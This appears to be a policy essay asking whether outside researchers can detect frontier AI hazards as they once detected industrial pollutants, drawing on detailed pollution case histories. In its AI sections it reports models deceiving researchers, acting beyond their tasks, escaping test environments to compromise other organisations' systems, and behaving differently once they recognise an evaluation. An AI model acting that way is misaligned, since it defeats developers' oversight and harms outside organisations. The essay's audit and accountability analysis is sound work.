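# Whether outside scientists can detect AI hazards the way they detected environmental pollutants

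## The question and the terms it needs

An outside scientist is a researcher who does not work for the company behind a hazard and does not need its permission to study that hazard. Such scientists have found many industrial pollutants, because a substance that leaves a factory ends up in air, water, soil or blood, where anyone with the right instruments can measure it. It is less clear whether they can find the hazards of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems in the same way, because the companies that build those systems keep much of the evidence on their own computers.

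A chemist who suspects a factory of polluting a river can collect water downstream and test it in a laboratory. Clabby (2017) credits Mark Strynar and Andy Lindstrom, chemists at the US Environmental Protection Agency, as the first to identify GenX and related chemicals in North Carolina's Cape Fear River, below a plant that DuPont built in the 1970s. GenX is one of the per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS), a large family of very durable industrial chemicals. Although Strynar and Lindstrom did not work for a university, they count as outsiders here because anyone can sample a public river without a manufacturer's consent.

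A researcher who wants to test GPT-6.1 Astra is worse placed, because outsiders cannot query the model unless OpenAI agrees. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which relays a report in *The Wall Street Journal*, says the company dropped the launch after internal tests in which the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Without access, an outsider cannot test the model to check these accounts or to measure how often the deception occurred.

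### The parts of a frontier model and who holds them

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at one year behind the state of the art. The evidence about a frontier model is in its weights, its training data, the developer's internal evaluations and the records of its use.

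A model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a weight as the strength of one connection in that network. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model, alter it and inspect its activity as it runs. The developers of the most capable models keep that file private, and an outsider can hardly train a copy, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. That cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

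Much training data comes from the public internet, so outsiders can in principle read a good deal of it. But they cannot see which pages the developer collected, which it threw out as harmful or duplicate, or how much artificially generated text it added. These choices matter for safety because a model that has learned from virology papers, for instance, may be of more help to someone with dangerous plans. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that without information about the data, researchers and auditors find it harder to assess such effects.

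An internal evaluation is a test that a developer runs on its own model, for example to see whether it can help a user write malicious software. The developer has the full results, but the public sees only what the developer chooses to put in a system card, the document that usually accompanies a release. Brundage and colleagues object that this public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test, and that readers cannot tell whether a company has softened or withheld bad results. A model that is never released may have no system card.

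Usage data are the developer's records of who uses a model, how often and for what, including their conversations. Users have their own conversations, and a firm that builds a product on someone else's model may have records of its own customers, but only the developer can look across most of these records. OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most settings inside and outside the company, which gives some idea of how much a developer can observe that an outsider cannot.

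A chatbot also contains more than a model. ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and software that processes the content passing through. Someone who types questions into it tests the whole system and may not be able to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it.

### Kinds of access

Most outsiders access a frontier model through a chat product or an application programming interface (API), a paid connection for sending inputs to a model on the developer's servers and receiving its outputs. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. To count as open source, a model must also come with such things as its source code and training data, though people disagree about exactly which.

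Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort access by what the tester can see. They took three of their terms from security and software testing and added "outside-the-box" themselves:

- Black-box access lets the tester choose inputs and observe outputs, and nothing else.
- Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as the probabilities from which the model picks its next word, or the activity of some of its units.
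- White-box access gives full use of the weights and the internal activity, including the freedom to train the model further.
- Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds a model: its training data, code and documentation, the details of its deployment and the findings of internal evaluations. Interviews with staff belong here too.

Other writers define these levels of access differently. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) allow that a black-box tester may sometimes see the model's chain of thought, the intermediate text it produces before an answer. Brundage and colleagues class this as grey-box access. Charnock and colleagues also include training data in white-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues class it as "outside-the-box" access. Casper and colleagues' older scheme is more useful for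 open-weight models, because a person who downloads the weights has access to the whole network but may still know almost nothing about its training data.

None of these terms specifies whose consent a tester needs. A student with enough computing power can get white-box access to an open-weight model without anyone's permission. She needs an agreement with the developer, or a law that requires the developer to grant access, to study a closed model in the same way. Even black-box access through an API depends on the developer, who can close accounts, and the monitoring that catches malicious users can also catch safety researchers. Outsiders may have no access at all before a model's release. Charnock and colleagues treat this as a separate category, in which evaluators can test only the commercial version and cannot warn of a dangerous capability until the product is on sale.

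Without a special agreement, then, an outsider can usually obtain the following for a model that its developer has released:

| Evidence | Through a chat product or API | From downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Yes, after any filters | Yes, without the developer's filters |
| Weights and internal activity | No, apart from a few values that some APIs return | Yes |
| Training data | No | Only if the developer also publishes them |
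| Internal evaluations | Published summaries | Published summaries |
| Usage data | The tester's own conversations | The tester's own use |

### Hazard, exposure and harm

A hazard is something that could cause damage. Exposure is who comes into contact with it, and how much. Harm is the damage that results. An outsider may be able to detect one of these but be unable to measure the others, so a claim that scientists "found" a danger is unclear until we know which of the three they found.

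In the Cape Fear River, the hazard was GenX and related chemicals. Exposure depended on who drank the water and how much of the chemicals remained after treatment. The affected supplies served more than 200,000 people. Harm would be any illness the chemicals caused. Three years after the first papers on GenX in the environment, NC State (2018) reported that scientists still knew little about its toxicity and had not determined how long it stays in the human body. Work on the hazard continued nonetheless, and McCord and Strynar (2019), in *Identification of Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances in the Cape Fear River*, distinguished 58 compounds of the same general type in samples from the river.

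Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them even when they are wrong, is an example of an AI hazard. An outsider can test for it by giving a chatbot false or self-destructive statements and counting how often it endorses them. Exposure is much harder to measure. It depends on how many people have such conversations, for how long, and whether they are children or people in distress. Most of that information is in the usage data. The harm might be emotional dependence, psychosis or self-harm, all of which Brundage and colleagues list among the risks that arise between people and AI systems. A doctor may see a patient with such a problem, but will not learn from the patient how many other users had the same kind of conversation and came to no harm.

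A model can also expose people to a hazard before anyone outside the company can use it. An AI agent, a system that carries out actions on a computer with little supervision, may reach other organisations' machines during a test. Those organisations have not bought or signed up for anything, and may not know that the developer exists.

### The argument to be tested

The comparison with pollution supports an argument for giving outsiders a right to look:

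1. Outside scientists found pollutants because they could sample without the polluter's permission.
2. The evidence of AI hazards lies mostly with developers.
3. Public access to models, open-weight models and visible incidents do not make up for this.
4. So outside detection of AI hazards needs access rights, that is, entitlements to evidence that a developer cannot refuse or withdraw at will.

Premise 1 is that outsiders found pollutants because they could take samples without permission. They also had instruments, salaries and somewhere to publish, so the premise holds only if sampling without permission made the difference. A pollutant whose danger showed only in a company's files would count against it, and so would one that went unnoticed for decades while anyone was free to look.

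Much of the support for premise 2 comes from events in summer 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had reached beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, an article in the journal *Science*, Holz credits the companies for reporting this but says that nobody outside them could discover, reproduce or verify what had happened. This is slightly overstated, because one of the victims discovered the intrusion itself. According to the online magazine Tech Policy Press, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, detected and contained it five days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Hugging Face still needed OpenAI to trace the intrusion to a test.

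The word "mostly" in premise 2 will cover more for some hazards than for others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media, much of which circulates in public, but it has to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for risks that may come with future capabilities.

Premise 3 is the most open to dispute. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that AI systems suit black-box audits unusually well. An auditor who suspects a firm of discrimination in hiring cannot make its recruiters judge the same application a thousand times, but she can easily ask a model the same question that many times, and the paper holds that its answers will match its behaviour in practice. Scientists cannot run such a repeatable experiment on a river. The weak point is the claim that the answers will match, because a model that recognises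 it is being tested may behave differently. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model which the company did release, showed more signs of this recognition, called evaluation awareness, than GPT-6 Astra.

Brundage and colleagues expect public products to become less informative for other reasons too. Developers may use their most dangerous systems only internally or sell them only to selected customers, and they may publish less for fear of helping criminals. As systems grow more complex, it also becomes harder to tell from an output how the system produced it. These are forecasts, but the first already has some support because the leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public.

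Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion also depends on rights working better than alternatives such as voluntary agreements between developers and auditors, or testing by governments. Charnock and colleagues warn that access could leak trade secrets, expose weights to theft and burden the developer's staff, though they think safeguards from other industries can contain most of these problems. A water sample poses no comparable risk to a factory, because nobody can use the sample to reproduce the factory.

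The answer matters politically because people often count independent science among the early-warning advantages of open societies, where a scientist can publish a finding that a company or a ministry would rather suppress, and a newspaper can print it. That advantage depends on scientists having something to measure. If an experiment stays on a company's servers, a researcher in an open society may know no more about it than a colleague in a censored country. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) make this point about the summer's incidents, which they believe no independent institution would have discovered if the companies had kept quiet. The wish for outside checks also exists beyond open societies. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong asks scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to treat verifiable safety as a shared scientific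 task, with checks that would not expose weights or trade secrets. Any government able to give orders to its developers could arrange such checks, so an open society that leaves access to the companies' discretion may have no advantage in early warning.

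## How pollutants were found without the polluter's permission

Whether outsiders found pollutants because they could sample without permission has to be judged case by case. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the closing chapter of an official history of environmental hazards, compares cases by the date of the first credible scientific warning and the date of official action. Judging the role of permission also requires knowing who held the material that the scientists measured and who else could repeat the measurement.

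### Polychlorinated biphenyls in Sweden

Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), mass-produced from 1929, are oily or waxy compounds that manufacturers put into transformers, paints, sealants and carbonless copy paper. Søren Jensen, a chemist in Stockholm, came across them in the 1960s while measuring the pesticide DDT in wildlife. His gas chromatograph, which separates the compounds in a sample and records them as peaks, showed some peaks that did not belong to DDT. The unknown compounds survived boiling in concentrated sulphuric acid. White-tailed sea eagles contained more of them than fish from the same areas, so Jensen concluded that living tissue did not easily break them down.

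Koppe and Keys, in their chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, say that Jensen detected the molecules in 1966 and needed two more years to show that they were PCBs. That second date must be too late, because New Scientist's *Report of a New Chemical Hazard* named the chemical in December 1966. By then Jensen had found PCBs in samples that did not belong to any company that made them: some 200 pike from different parts of Sweden, an eagle found dead in the Stockholm archipelago, and hair from himself, his wife and their five-month-old daughter. He concluded that the baby had taken in the PCBs with her mother's milk.

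Jensen also wanted to know when the contamination had begun. The Swedish National Museum of Natural History had eagle feathers going back to 1880, and the earliest in which he found PCBs came from 1944. The older feathers gave him a baseline from before the pollution reached the eagles, although nobody had kept them for that purpose.

Monsanto, the US producer of PCBs, publicly denied that the residues were PCBs and called for worldwide research, but it conceded in an internal 1969 plan that the problem covered the whole United States. Other people could repeat the test, however. For Sports Illustrated's *Poison roams our coastal seas* (1970), fishermen, biologists and two state fish-and-game departments collected coastal fish, generally five to 15 of each species from each place. They sent frozen samples to a laboratory in Madison, Wisconsin, which found high PCB residues in the eggs of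 bass from New York and California.

Officials could still ignore such results. Sports Illustrated's *Poisoned fish troubled waters* (1975) describes how its writer told the head of New York's Bureau of Fisheries in February 1971 about PCBs in striped bass from the Hudson River. The eggs contained 11.4 parts per million and the flesh 4.01. The writer suggested warning fishermen not to eat the eggs and received a derisive reply. State and federal scientists later found PCBs in many other Hudson species.

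Sweden banned PCBs in 1972, six years after Jensen's finding, for "open" uses such as paints and sealants, from which they escaped freely. US production ended in 1979, and some eastern European countries kept making PCBs on a large scale until the mid-1980s.

### Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that industry used in refrigerators and spray cans because they are not flammable, have very low toxicity and hardly react with anything. Du Pont began producing them on an industrial scale in 1930. In the early 1970s James Lovelock, an independent British scientist, measured them in the open air with the electron capture detector, which he had invented and which responds to tiny amounts of chlorinated compounds. Jensen had used the same kind of detector to find PCBs. The survey Lovelock and two colleagues published in 1973 showed that CFCs had spread around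 the world and that nearly all the gas ever released was still in the atmosphere.

Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, then asked what would eventually happen to gases that nothing in the lower atmosphere destroyed. In The Scientist's *Atmospheric Chemistry* he recalls proposing the project in 1973 to the US Atomic Energy Commission, which had paid for his radiochemical research since 1956. He and Mario Molina, a postdoctoral researcher, soon worked out that CFCs would last 50 to 150 years on average. In 1974 Molina and Rowland, in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, predicted that the gases would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break chlorine atoms (Cl) off them. The chlorine would then destroy ozone (O₃) in two steps:

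Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom that attacks an ozone molecule is freed by a second reaction, so one atom can destroy many. Molina and Rowland worked this out from chemistry and published measurements, without needing Du Pont's files.

In 1977 the United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants, although nobody had observed ozone loss. US law required only a "reasonable expectation" of harm. Du Pont had promised in a 1975 newspaper advertisement to stop making any compound that reputable evidence showed to be dangerous, but until 1986 it denied that such evidence existed. In the early 1980s the evidence seemed to support the company, as computer models predicted only small ozone losses and observations showed no significant trend.

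The contrary evidence came from the British Antarctic Survey, whose ozone measurements date back to the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *25th anniversary of the discovery of the ozone hole*. In May 1985, *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin) reported that springtime ozone had fallen steeply. UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* states that by 1984 the ozone layer over the survey's Halley station was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades. *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone* (Solomon, Garcia and colleagues) similarly reports a loss of about 30%, beginning around 1975.

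NASA's satellite had also recorded the low ozone values, but its software had flagged them as suspect, and scientists were still re-examining them when the British paper appeared. NASA confirmed the loss in October 1985. Its data showed that the October minimum had fallen by 40% since 1979.

Joseph Farman, who led the British work, also wrote the chapter on CFCs in the European Environment Agency's history. In it, he says that the measurements began solely as scientific exploration and that the finding surprised his own team. He adds that such monitoring is hard to fund because nobody can pay indefinitely for every record that might reveal a problem. In September 1987, 28 months after his paper, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which restricted CFCs worldwide.

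### PFOS in wildlife

Perfluorooctane sulfonate (PFOS) belongs to the same PFAS family as the GenX in the Cape Fear River. The US company 3M began making PFOS chemicals in about 1950 for products such as stain repellents and firefighting foam. Outsiders had an early hint that such compounds were in people. *Global Biomonitoring of PFCs* (Giesy et al., 2001) cites a 1968 paper by D. R. Taves that reported two forms of fluoride in human blood serum. It took another three decades for chemists to have a method that could identify individual fluorinated chemicals in tissue and measure how much of each was present.

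John Giesy and Kurunthachalam Kannan, toxicologists at Michigan State University, reported the first worldwide results in *Global distribution of perfluorooctane sulfonate in wildlife* (2001). They found PFOS in fish, birds and marine mammals from the Great Lakes, the Baltic, the Mediterranean, the Arctic and the North Pacific. Animals near cities and industry contained more PFOS than those from remote seas. Mink and bald eagles had higher concentrations than the food they ate, so the chemical was building up along the food chain. The blood plasma of bald eagles from the US Midwest contained an average of 330 nanograms per millilitre, and one bird's contained 2,220.

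This case supports the premise less well than it first appears to, because 3M helped to produce the science. *Perfluorooctanesulfonate and Related Fluorochemicals in Fish-Eating Water Birds* (Giesy and Kannan, June 2001) compiled results of a global survey, and its cover reads "Prepared for: 3M". The method for measuring these chemicals in tissue, which Giesy and his colleagues also cite, came from a team that included 3M's own chemist Kristen Hansen. 3M had announced in May 2000 that it would stop making PFOS, a year before the wildlife paper. Anyone could have collected the eagles' blood, and once the method was public, laboratories with no tie to 3M could measure the chemical for themselves. US regulators restricted new uses of PFOS-related chemicals in 2002, and an international treaty on persistent pollutants added PFOS in 2009.

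### Lead in Flint's tap water

In April 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped buying treated water from Detroit and began drawing its supply from the Flint River. It did not add the chemical that keeps water from corroding pipes, so lead from the pipes entered the water. The polluter was a public authority, and residents could collect the evidence from their own kitchen taps.

In February 2015 the city of Flint measured 104 parts per billion of lead in the water at the home of LeeAnne Walters, who had complained about it. The federal limit for action is 15. Officials blamed the plumbing in her house. Walters turned to Marc Edwards, an engineer at Virginia Tech, whose team sent 300 sampling kits to residents that August. The residents filled and returned more than 250. A tenth of the samples contained about 25 parts per billion or more. The city had reported 11 on the same measure, after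 the state told it to leave out two high samples.

Without the residents' samples, the official figure would have been the only citywide one. State officials at first disputed the Virginia Tech results, but they could not stop residents from sampling their own taps. Flint switched back to Detroit's water on 16 October 2015, eight months after the test at Walters's home and less than two months after the citywide sampling.

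### The years when nobody looked

| Hazard | Large-scale release began | Outsiders' finding | First official restriction or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCBs | 1929 | 1966 | 1972, Sweden |
| CFCs | 1930 | 1973 in air worldwide; 1985 ozone loss | 1977, United States |
| PFOS | about 1950 | 2001 | 2002, United States |
| Lead in Flint | 2014 | 2015 | 2015 |

The three synthetic chemicals went undetected for far longer than it took officials to first restrict them after detection. PCBs were in the environment for 37 years before Jensen identified them. Any chemist was free to sample Baltic fish during that time, but finding PCBs took a sufficiently sensitive instrument and a reason to use it. Even then luck played a part, since Jensen was studying a different chemical.

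Farman thinks that a conventional risk assessment of CFCs in 1965 would have found no known grounds for concern. Laboratory work from 1907 and 1934 had shown that chlorine helps decompose ozone, but he sees no sign that anyone applied this finding to CFCs in the 1960s.

So premise 1 holds in a weaker form. Sampling without permission let outsiders detect these pollutants and let others check their findings when a company or an authority objected, but it did not ensure early detection.

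### Finding a substance and proving harm

A chemist who finds a compound in an eagle has shown that the eagle was exposed to it. To show that the compound is harmful, researchers have to compare animals or people with different exposures and rule out other causes. In 1966, New Scientist noted that nobody yet knew what level of PCB in the environment was dangerous.

Much of the early evidence of harm to the public came from an accident. In 1968 about 1,800 people in Japan fell ill after eating rice oil that contained PCBs, probably from a leaking heating pipe. Their symptoms included severe acne, headaches and swollen joints. Scientists debated whether the PCBs or their breakdown products had caused the illness. In the Baltic, nearly 80% of female seals were infertile by the 1970s, and damage to the uterus was associated with high levels of contaminants, especially PCBs. But the seals also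 carried a lot of DDT, which made it harder to attribute the damage to PCBs alone.

The chemistry of PCBs caused further confusion. They can take 209 forms, which differ in the number and position of their chlorine atoms and in toxicity. The mixture also changes as it passes through a food chain. When researchers fed mink contaminated fish from the Great Lakes, the mink suffered about as much liver and reproductive damage as others that had eaten three times as much PCB in a commercial mixture. Tests on the product as sold could therefore underestimate the danger of the PCBs in the fish.

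Evidence on children took longer still. In 1996, 30 years after Jensen's finding, Jacobson and Jacobson reported on 11-year-olds whose prenatal exposure they had estimated. Children with higher exposure had lower IQ scores and were more than twice as likely to be two years behind in reading. The researchers had to follow families for over a decade to get this result, which they could not have obtained from samples of fish or feathers.

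Scientists could see the damage to the ozone layer before they were certain of its cause. A review by NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, compares chemical explanations of the hole with explanations based on air movements. In one chemical theory, the ozone was destroyed by nitrogen oxides that solar activity produced high in the atmosphere. To test the competing explanations, US scientists went to Antarctica in 1986 and flew aircraft into the hole in 1987. The Open University says that governments agreed the Montreal Protocol before there was evidence linking the hole to CFCs. Farman objects that the 1986 expedition had already found much evidence of a chemical cause. These accounts can both be right, because a chemical cause need not be CFCs, and in either case governments acted before the proof was complete. It would not have been sensible to wait for a rise in skin cancer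 either, because the disease typically appears 30 to 40 years after exposure.

For PFOS, the 2001 paper found the chemical almost everywhere and harm nowhere. Concentrations in wildlife were below those that injured laboratory animals.

Flint was quicker because doctors already knew that lead harms children. Once residents had measured it in their water, nobody needed a new study of its effects to justify action. Mona Hanna-Attisha, a local paediatrician, used hospital records to show that children were absorbing the lead. The share of children under five with raised blood lead levels rose from 2.4% before the change of water supply to 4.9% after it. These figures still measured exposure, not harm, and she could produce them only because she had access to medical records.

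### A checklist for outside detection

These cases suggest six questions to ask of any hazard that outsiders hope to detect:

1. Did evidence leave the site? PCBs leaked from products and waste, and CFCs escaped from spray cans, much as the lead in petrol left through exhaust pipes.
2. Did it persist? CFCs stay in the air for decades. Lead in a tap runs away with the water, but Flint's pipes kept releasing more.
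3. Did it collect somewhere open to others? Wildlife, the atmosphere and household taps all met this condition.
4. Could an instrument in outside hands measure it? For PFOS the answer was no for about half a century.
5. Was there an uncontaminated baseline? Jensen had old feathers and Farman had ozone readings from the 1950s.
6. Could a rival laboratory repeat the test? Others could catch more fish, and NASA could check the ozone from space.

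Once its product was in use, a polluter could do little to change most of these answers. Monsanto could dispute Jensen's results, but it could not remove the PCBs from the eagles or close the museum.

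## Pollution hazards that outsiders could not sample

PCBs, CFCs, PFOS and the lead in Flint's water are favourable examples for premise 1, because in each case the evidence reached a place open to outsiders. Other industrial hazards, such as asbestos, vinyl chloride, PFOA (a relative of PFOS) and Volkswagen's diesel cars, came to light late, or only through records that an employer, a union or a court held. These cases make it harder to credit outsiders' discoveries to sampling without permission.

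### Asbestos and the union rolls

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral once common in insulation and fireproofing. Its effect on the lungs was publicly known. According to *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States*, the first descriptions of asbestos disease appeared in 1918, when a radiology journal reported changes in the X-rays of 15 exposed people. American and Canadian insurers soon began refusing to cover asbestos workers because of the expected cost. The first official US compensation claim, in 1927, was for a foreman in a Massachusetts plant.

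Asbestos manufacturers could see more than doctors could, because the cases arose among their own employees. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues write in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) that the manufacturers were among the first to notice that asbestos damaged the lungs, and that they kept quiet because they had no remedy that would have preserved their profits.

Lung cancer was harder to attribute to asbestos than lung scarring was, because people who have never handled asbestos also get lung cancer. A doctor who sees ten asbestos workers with lung cancer can't judge whether ten is too many unless she knows how many workers the cases came from. She also has to follow those workers for decades, because the cancers take that long to appear.

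In 1955, the British epidemiologist Richard Doll compared deaths among asbestos workers with those expected from the death rates of the male population. He followed 113 men who had worked for at least 20 years where they were likely to be exposed. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* reports that 39 of the men died, compared with 15.4 expected, and that 11 had lung cancer, compared with 0.8 expected.

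Irving Selikoff, a physician in New York, worked on a far larger scale because he could use the membership rolls of the insulation workers' union. He and his colleagues followed 17,800 members from 1967 to 1979. *Mesothelioma mortality in asbestos workers* reports that they found about four times the expected amount of lung cancer. They also found many cases of mesothelioma, an otherwise rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, with 87 tumours in the chest and 149 in the abdomen among members up to the age of 80. The researchers could sort these cases by each member's age at first exposure and the years since then.

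Air samples from a building site would have shown that workers were exposed to asbestos fibres, but not who had breathed the dust for 30 years or what they died of. Selikoff could find this out without the manufacturers' permission, but he needed the union's help.

Secrecy explains only part of this delay. *Global Asbestos Disaster* notes that the International Labour Organization linked asbestos to cancer in 1938, in an encyclopedia anyone could read, yet its members did not adopt a convention on asbestos until 1986. For much of that time, nobody had counted enough workers to show how large the problem was.

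### Vinyl chloride and the secrecy agreement

Manufacturers make the plastic PVC from a gas called vinyl chloride. *Vinyl chloride* (Soffritti, Sass and colleagues) reconstructs what the companies knew about the gas, largely from internal documents disclosed in lawsuits. In 1954 the trade association of US chemical manufacturers set a workplace limit of 500 parts per million (ppm). In 1959 a toxicologist at Dow Chemical wrote to B. F. Goodrich, another producer, that he expected "rather appreciable injury" to people who worked full time at that level, and asked Goodrich to keep his opinion in confidence (quoted in Sass, Castleman and Wallinga, *Vinyl Chloride*, 2005). Dow published its animal experiments in 1961, but the US limit stayed at 500 ppm until 1974.

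Companies guarded the evidence on cancer more closely. In July 1971 Cesare Maltoni, a cancer researcher in Bologna, began a series of experiments that eventually used more than 7,000 animals. They cost over $2 million, most of it public money, with chemical companies paying the rest. By late 1972 he had found liver and kidney cancers in animals that breathed 250 ppm every day, half the limit for workers. European companies told US manufacturers about these results under a written agreement to keep them secret. At a meeting in Washington that November, a representative of the British company ICI refused to discuss the European work until everyone had cleared the tables of note paper.

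In January 1973 the US National Institute of Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) issued a mandatory request for all information on the hazards of vinyl chloride. When industry representatives met NIOSH officials on 17 July, they mentioned an earlier experiment in which rats developed cancer at 30,000 ppm, but left out Maltoni's finding of cancers at 250 ppm. The legal duty to disclose failed because the companies decided what to hand over and NIOSH could not tell that anything was missing.

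NIOSH could have learned of the cancers elsewhere, since Maltoni had presented his early results at a conference in Bologna that April, but regulators and most other scientists seem not to have noticed. Outside laboratories with enough money and time could also have produced their own animal evidence by buying the gas and exposing rats to it.

Outside scientists had no access to the evidence of harm to people. John Creech, a Goodrich physician, knew of four workers at the company's plant in Louisville, Kentucky, who had died of liver angiosarcoma between 1968 and 1973. This cancer killed only about two dozen people a year in the United States. A hospital doctor who saw one of the four would have had little reason to suspect their workplace, but Creech knew that all of them had worked in the same section of the plant.

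Goodrich told the government on 22 January 1974 that it was investigating three of the deaths. US regulators cut the limit to 50 ppm within three months and to 1 ppm later that year. Soffritti and colleagues believe that Maltoni's results influenced Goodrich's decision to come forward. If so, the independent experiment helped open the company's records, although it had failed to alert the authorities directly.

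Even after the disclosure, the conclusions depended on which workers a study included. In an epidemiological study commissioned by the industry, workers' overall death rate was only 75% of the rate among US men. A lower rate was partly to be expected, because people with jobs are on average healthier than a population that includes those too ill to work. Experts at NIOSH also objected that the study had left out about three-quarters of the workers with the longest exposure, who were most likely to have developed cancer. An independent investigator, Joseph Wagoner, traced more of these workers and calculated that cancer deaths were 57% higher than expected.

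The industry disputes some of this history. In *Vinyl Chloride and U.S. EPA Research*, a letter from the American Chemistry Council, Price (2005) accuses Sass and colleagues of misrepresentation. Her objections concern later research on cancers outside the liver and how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviewed it. They do not bear on the results the companies withheld in 1973.

### PFOA and the courts

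PFOA is a PFAS chemical that DuPont used to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. It lasts for years in water and blood, so it meets most of the conditions for outside detection, but people outside the industry did not know what to look for. *The C8 Health Project* (Frisbee, Brooks and colleagues, 2009) traces the case to a family who sold part of their farmland to DuPont in 1984. The company used the land as a dump for waste from the plant. The family did not know which chemicals were in the dump, but they came to blame them for their own illnesses and the deaths of almost 300 cattle.

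DuPont's files began to come out through a lawsuit filed in 1998, because each side in a US lawsuit can make the other hand over relevant documents, a procedure known as discovery. *The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) examines 39 industry documents dated between 1961 and 2006 and concludes that companies knew by 1970 that PFAS were "highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when ingested". The public had no established evidence of toxicity until the late 1990s.

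Robert Bilott, the lawyer who sued DuPont, had gathered all 39 documents for his litigation, so they are not a balanced sample of the companies' files. Some evidence was also public. In 1980 the medical director of 3M published a study that found raised levels of fluorinated chemicals in workers' blood, though he concluded that they caused no ill effects. But independent scientists may have been unable to follow this up, because until at least 1990 they could not buy PFOA with a radioactive label, which researchers use to trace a chemical through the body.

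The US Toxic Substances Control Act requires companies to report evidence of substantial risk to the EPA. In 2004, after the family's lawsuit had revealed what DuPont knew, the EPA took action against the company for failing to report it. DuPont settled for $16.45 million, less than 2% of its yearly revenue from PFOA. As with vinyl chloride, the authorities had relied on a company to report evidence against its own product.

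A second lawsuit, on behalf of residents whose drinking water contained PFOA, led to a health survey as well as the release of documents. DuPont settled the suit in November 2004 for $107 million, part of which paid for the survey. In 2005 and 2006 the survey enrolled 69,030 people who had lived, worked or gone to school in one of six contaminated water districts for at least a year. Participants received $150 for filling in a questionnaire and $250 more for giving blood. Their average PFOA level (a geometric mean, which limits the effect of extreme values) was 32.91 nanograms per millilitre, 500% above the published figure for Americans in general. The organisers had a second laboratory check some of the samples, which revealed a calibration error of about 30% in the early results, and the first laboratory then retested about 25,000 samples.

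The settlement also created a panel of three epidemiologists to decide whether PFOA probably caused disease. *Ulcerative Colitis and Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) in a Highly Exposed Population* reports that the panel conducted 11 studies over five years and re-interviewed 32,712 of the survey's participants. The panel still needed the polluter's records. *Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) Exposures and Incident Cancers among Adults* describes how researchers added a group of 6,026 workers that DuPont had assembled for a mortality study.

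According to Gaber and colleagues, the panel's reports in 2011 were the first to publicly establish that PFOA harms people. The diseases linked to it included kidney and testicular cancer, ulcerative colitis and high blood pressure in pregnancy. A chemist with the right method could have found PFOA in the local water years earlier. Linking it to these diseases required blood samples, medical histories and a record of where tens of thousands of people had lived, and money from the court case paid for collecting them.

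### Volkswagen and the official test

The evidence of Volkswagen's excess emissions was in cars that its customers owned and drove on public roads. In 2006 the company's engineers realised that they could not build a diesel engine that would both meet new US limits on nitrogen oxides and attract enough buyers. The Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* sets out what Volkswagen later admitted doing instead. US regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, using published driving patterns. The engineers wrote software that recognised those patterns and made the car run cleanly. On the road, the software switched the car to a different mode, in which emissions sometimes reached 35 times the limit. A later version also checked whether the steering wheel was turning, because a car on rollers does not need steering.

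From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen and its subsidiaries sold about 585,000 vehicles in the United States with software that recognised emissions tests and turned on full pollution controls only during them. Some engineers had objected to the software in 2006, but a supervisor told them to go ahead and, in effect, not to get caught. Regulators had the cars, a laboratory and the power to forbid sales, but their standard test could not reveal the cheating. A similar concern with AI models is that they could recognise a test and behave differently during it.

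The discrepancy came to light when the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit organisation, hired a team at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. CarAdvice's *How a university team revealed Volkswagen’s emissions testing defeat device in 2014* puts the cost at about $50,000 and says the cars were rented. The ICCT wanted real-world figures to support its campaign for stricter European limits and was not looking for fraud.

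The team tested the cars between March and May 2013, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019). The summary of the ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* reports that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the nitrogen oxide limit and another 5 to 20 times. The third car stayed at or below the limit except on hilly rural roads. The two dirtier cars, both Volkswagens, passed the standard test in the California air regulator's laboratory.

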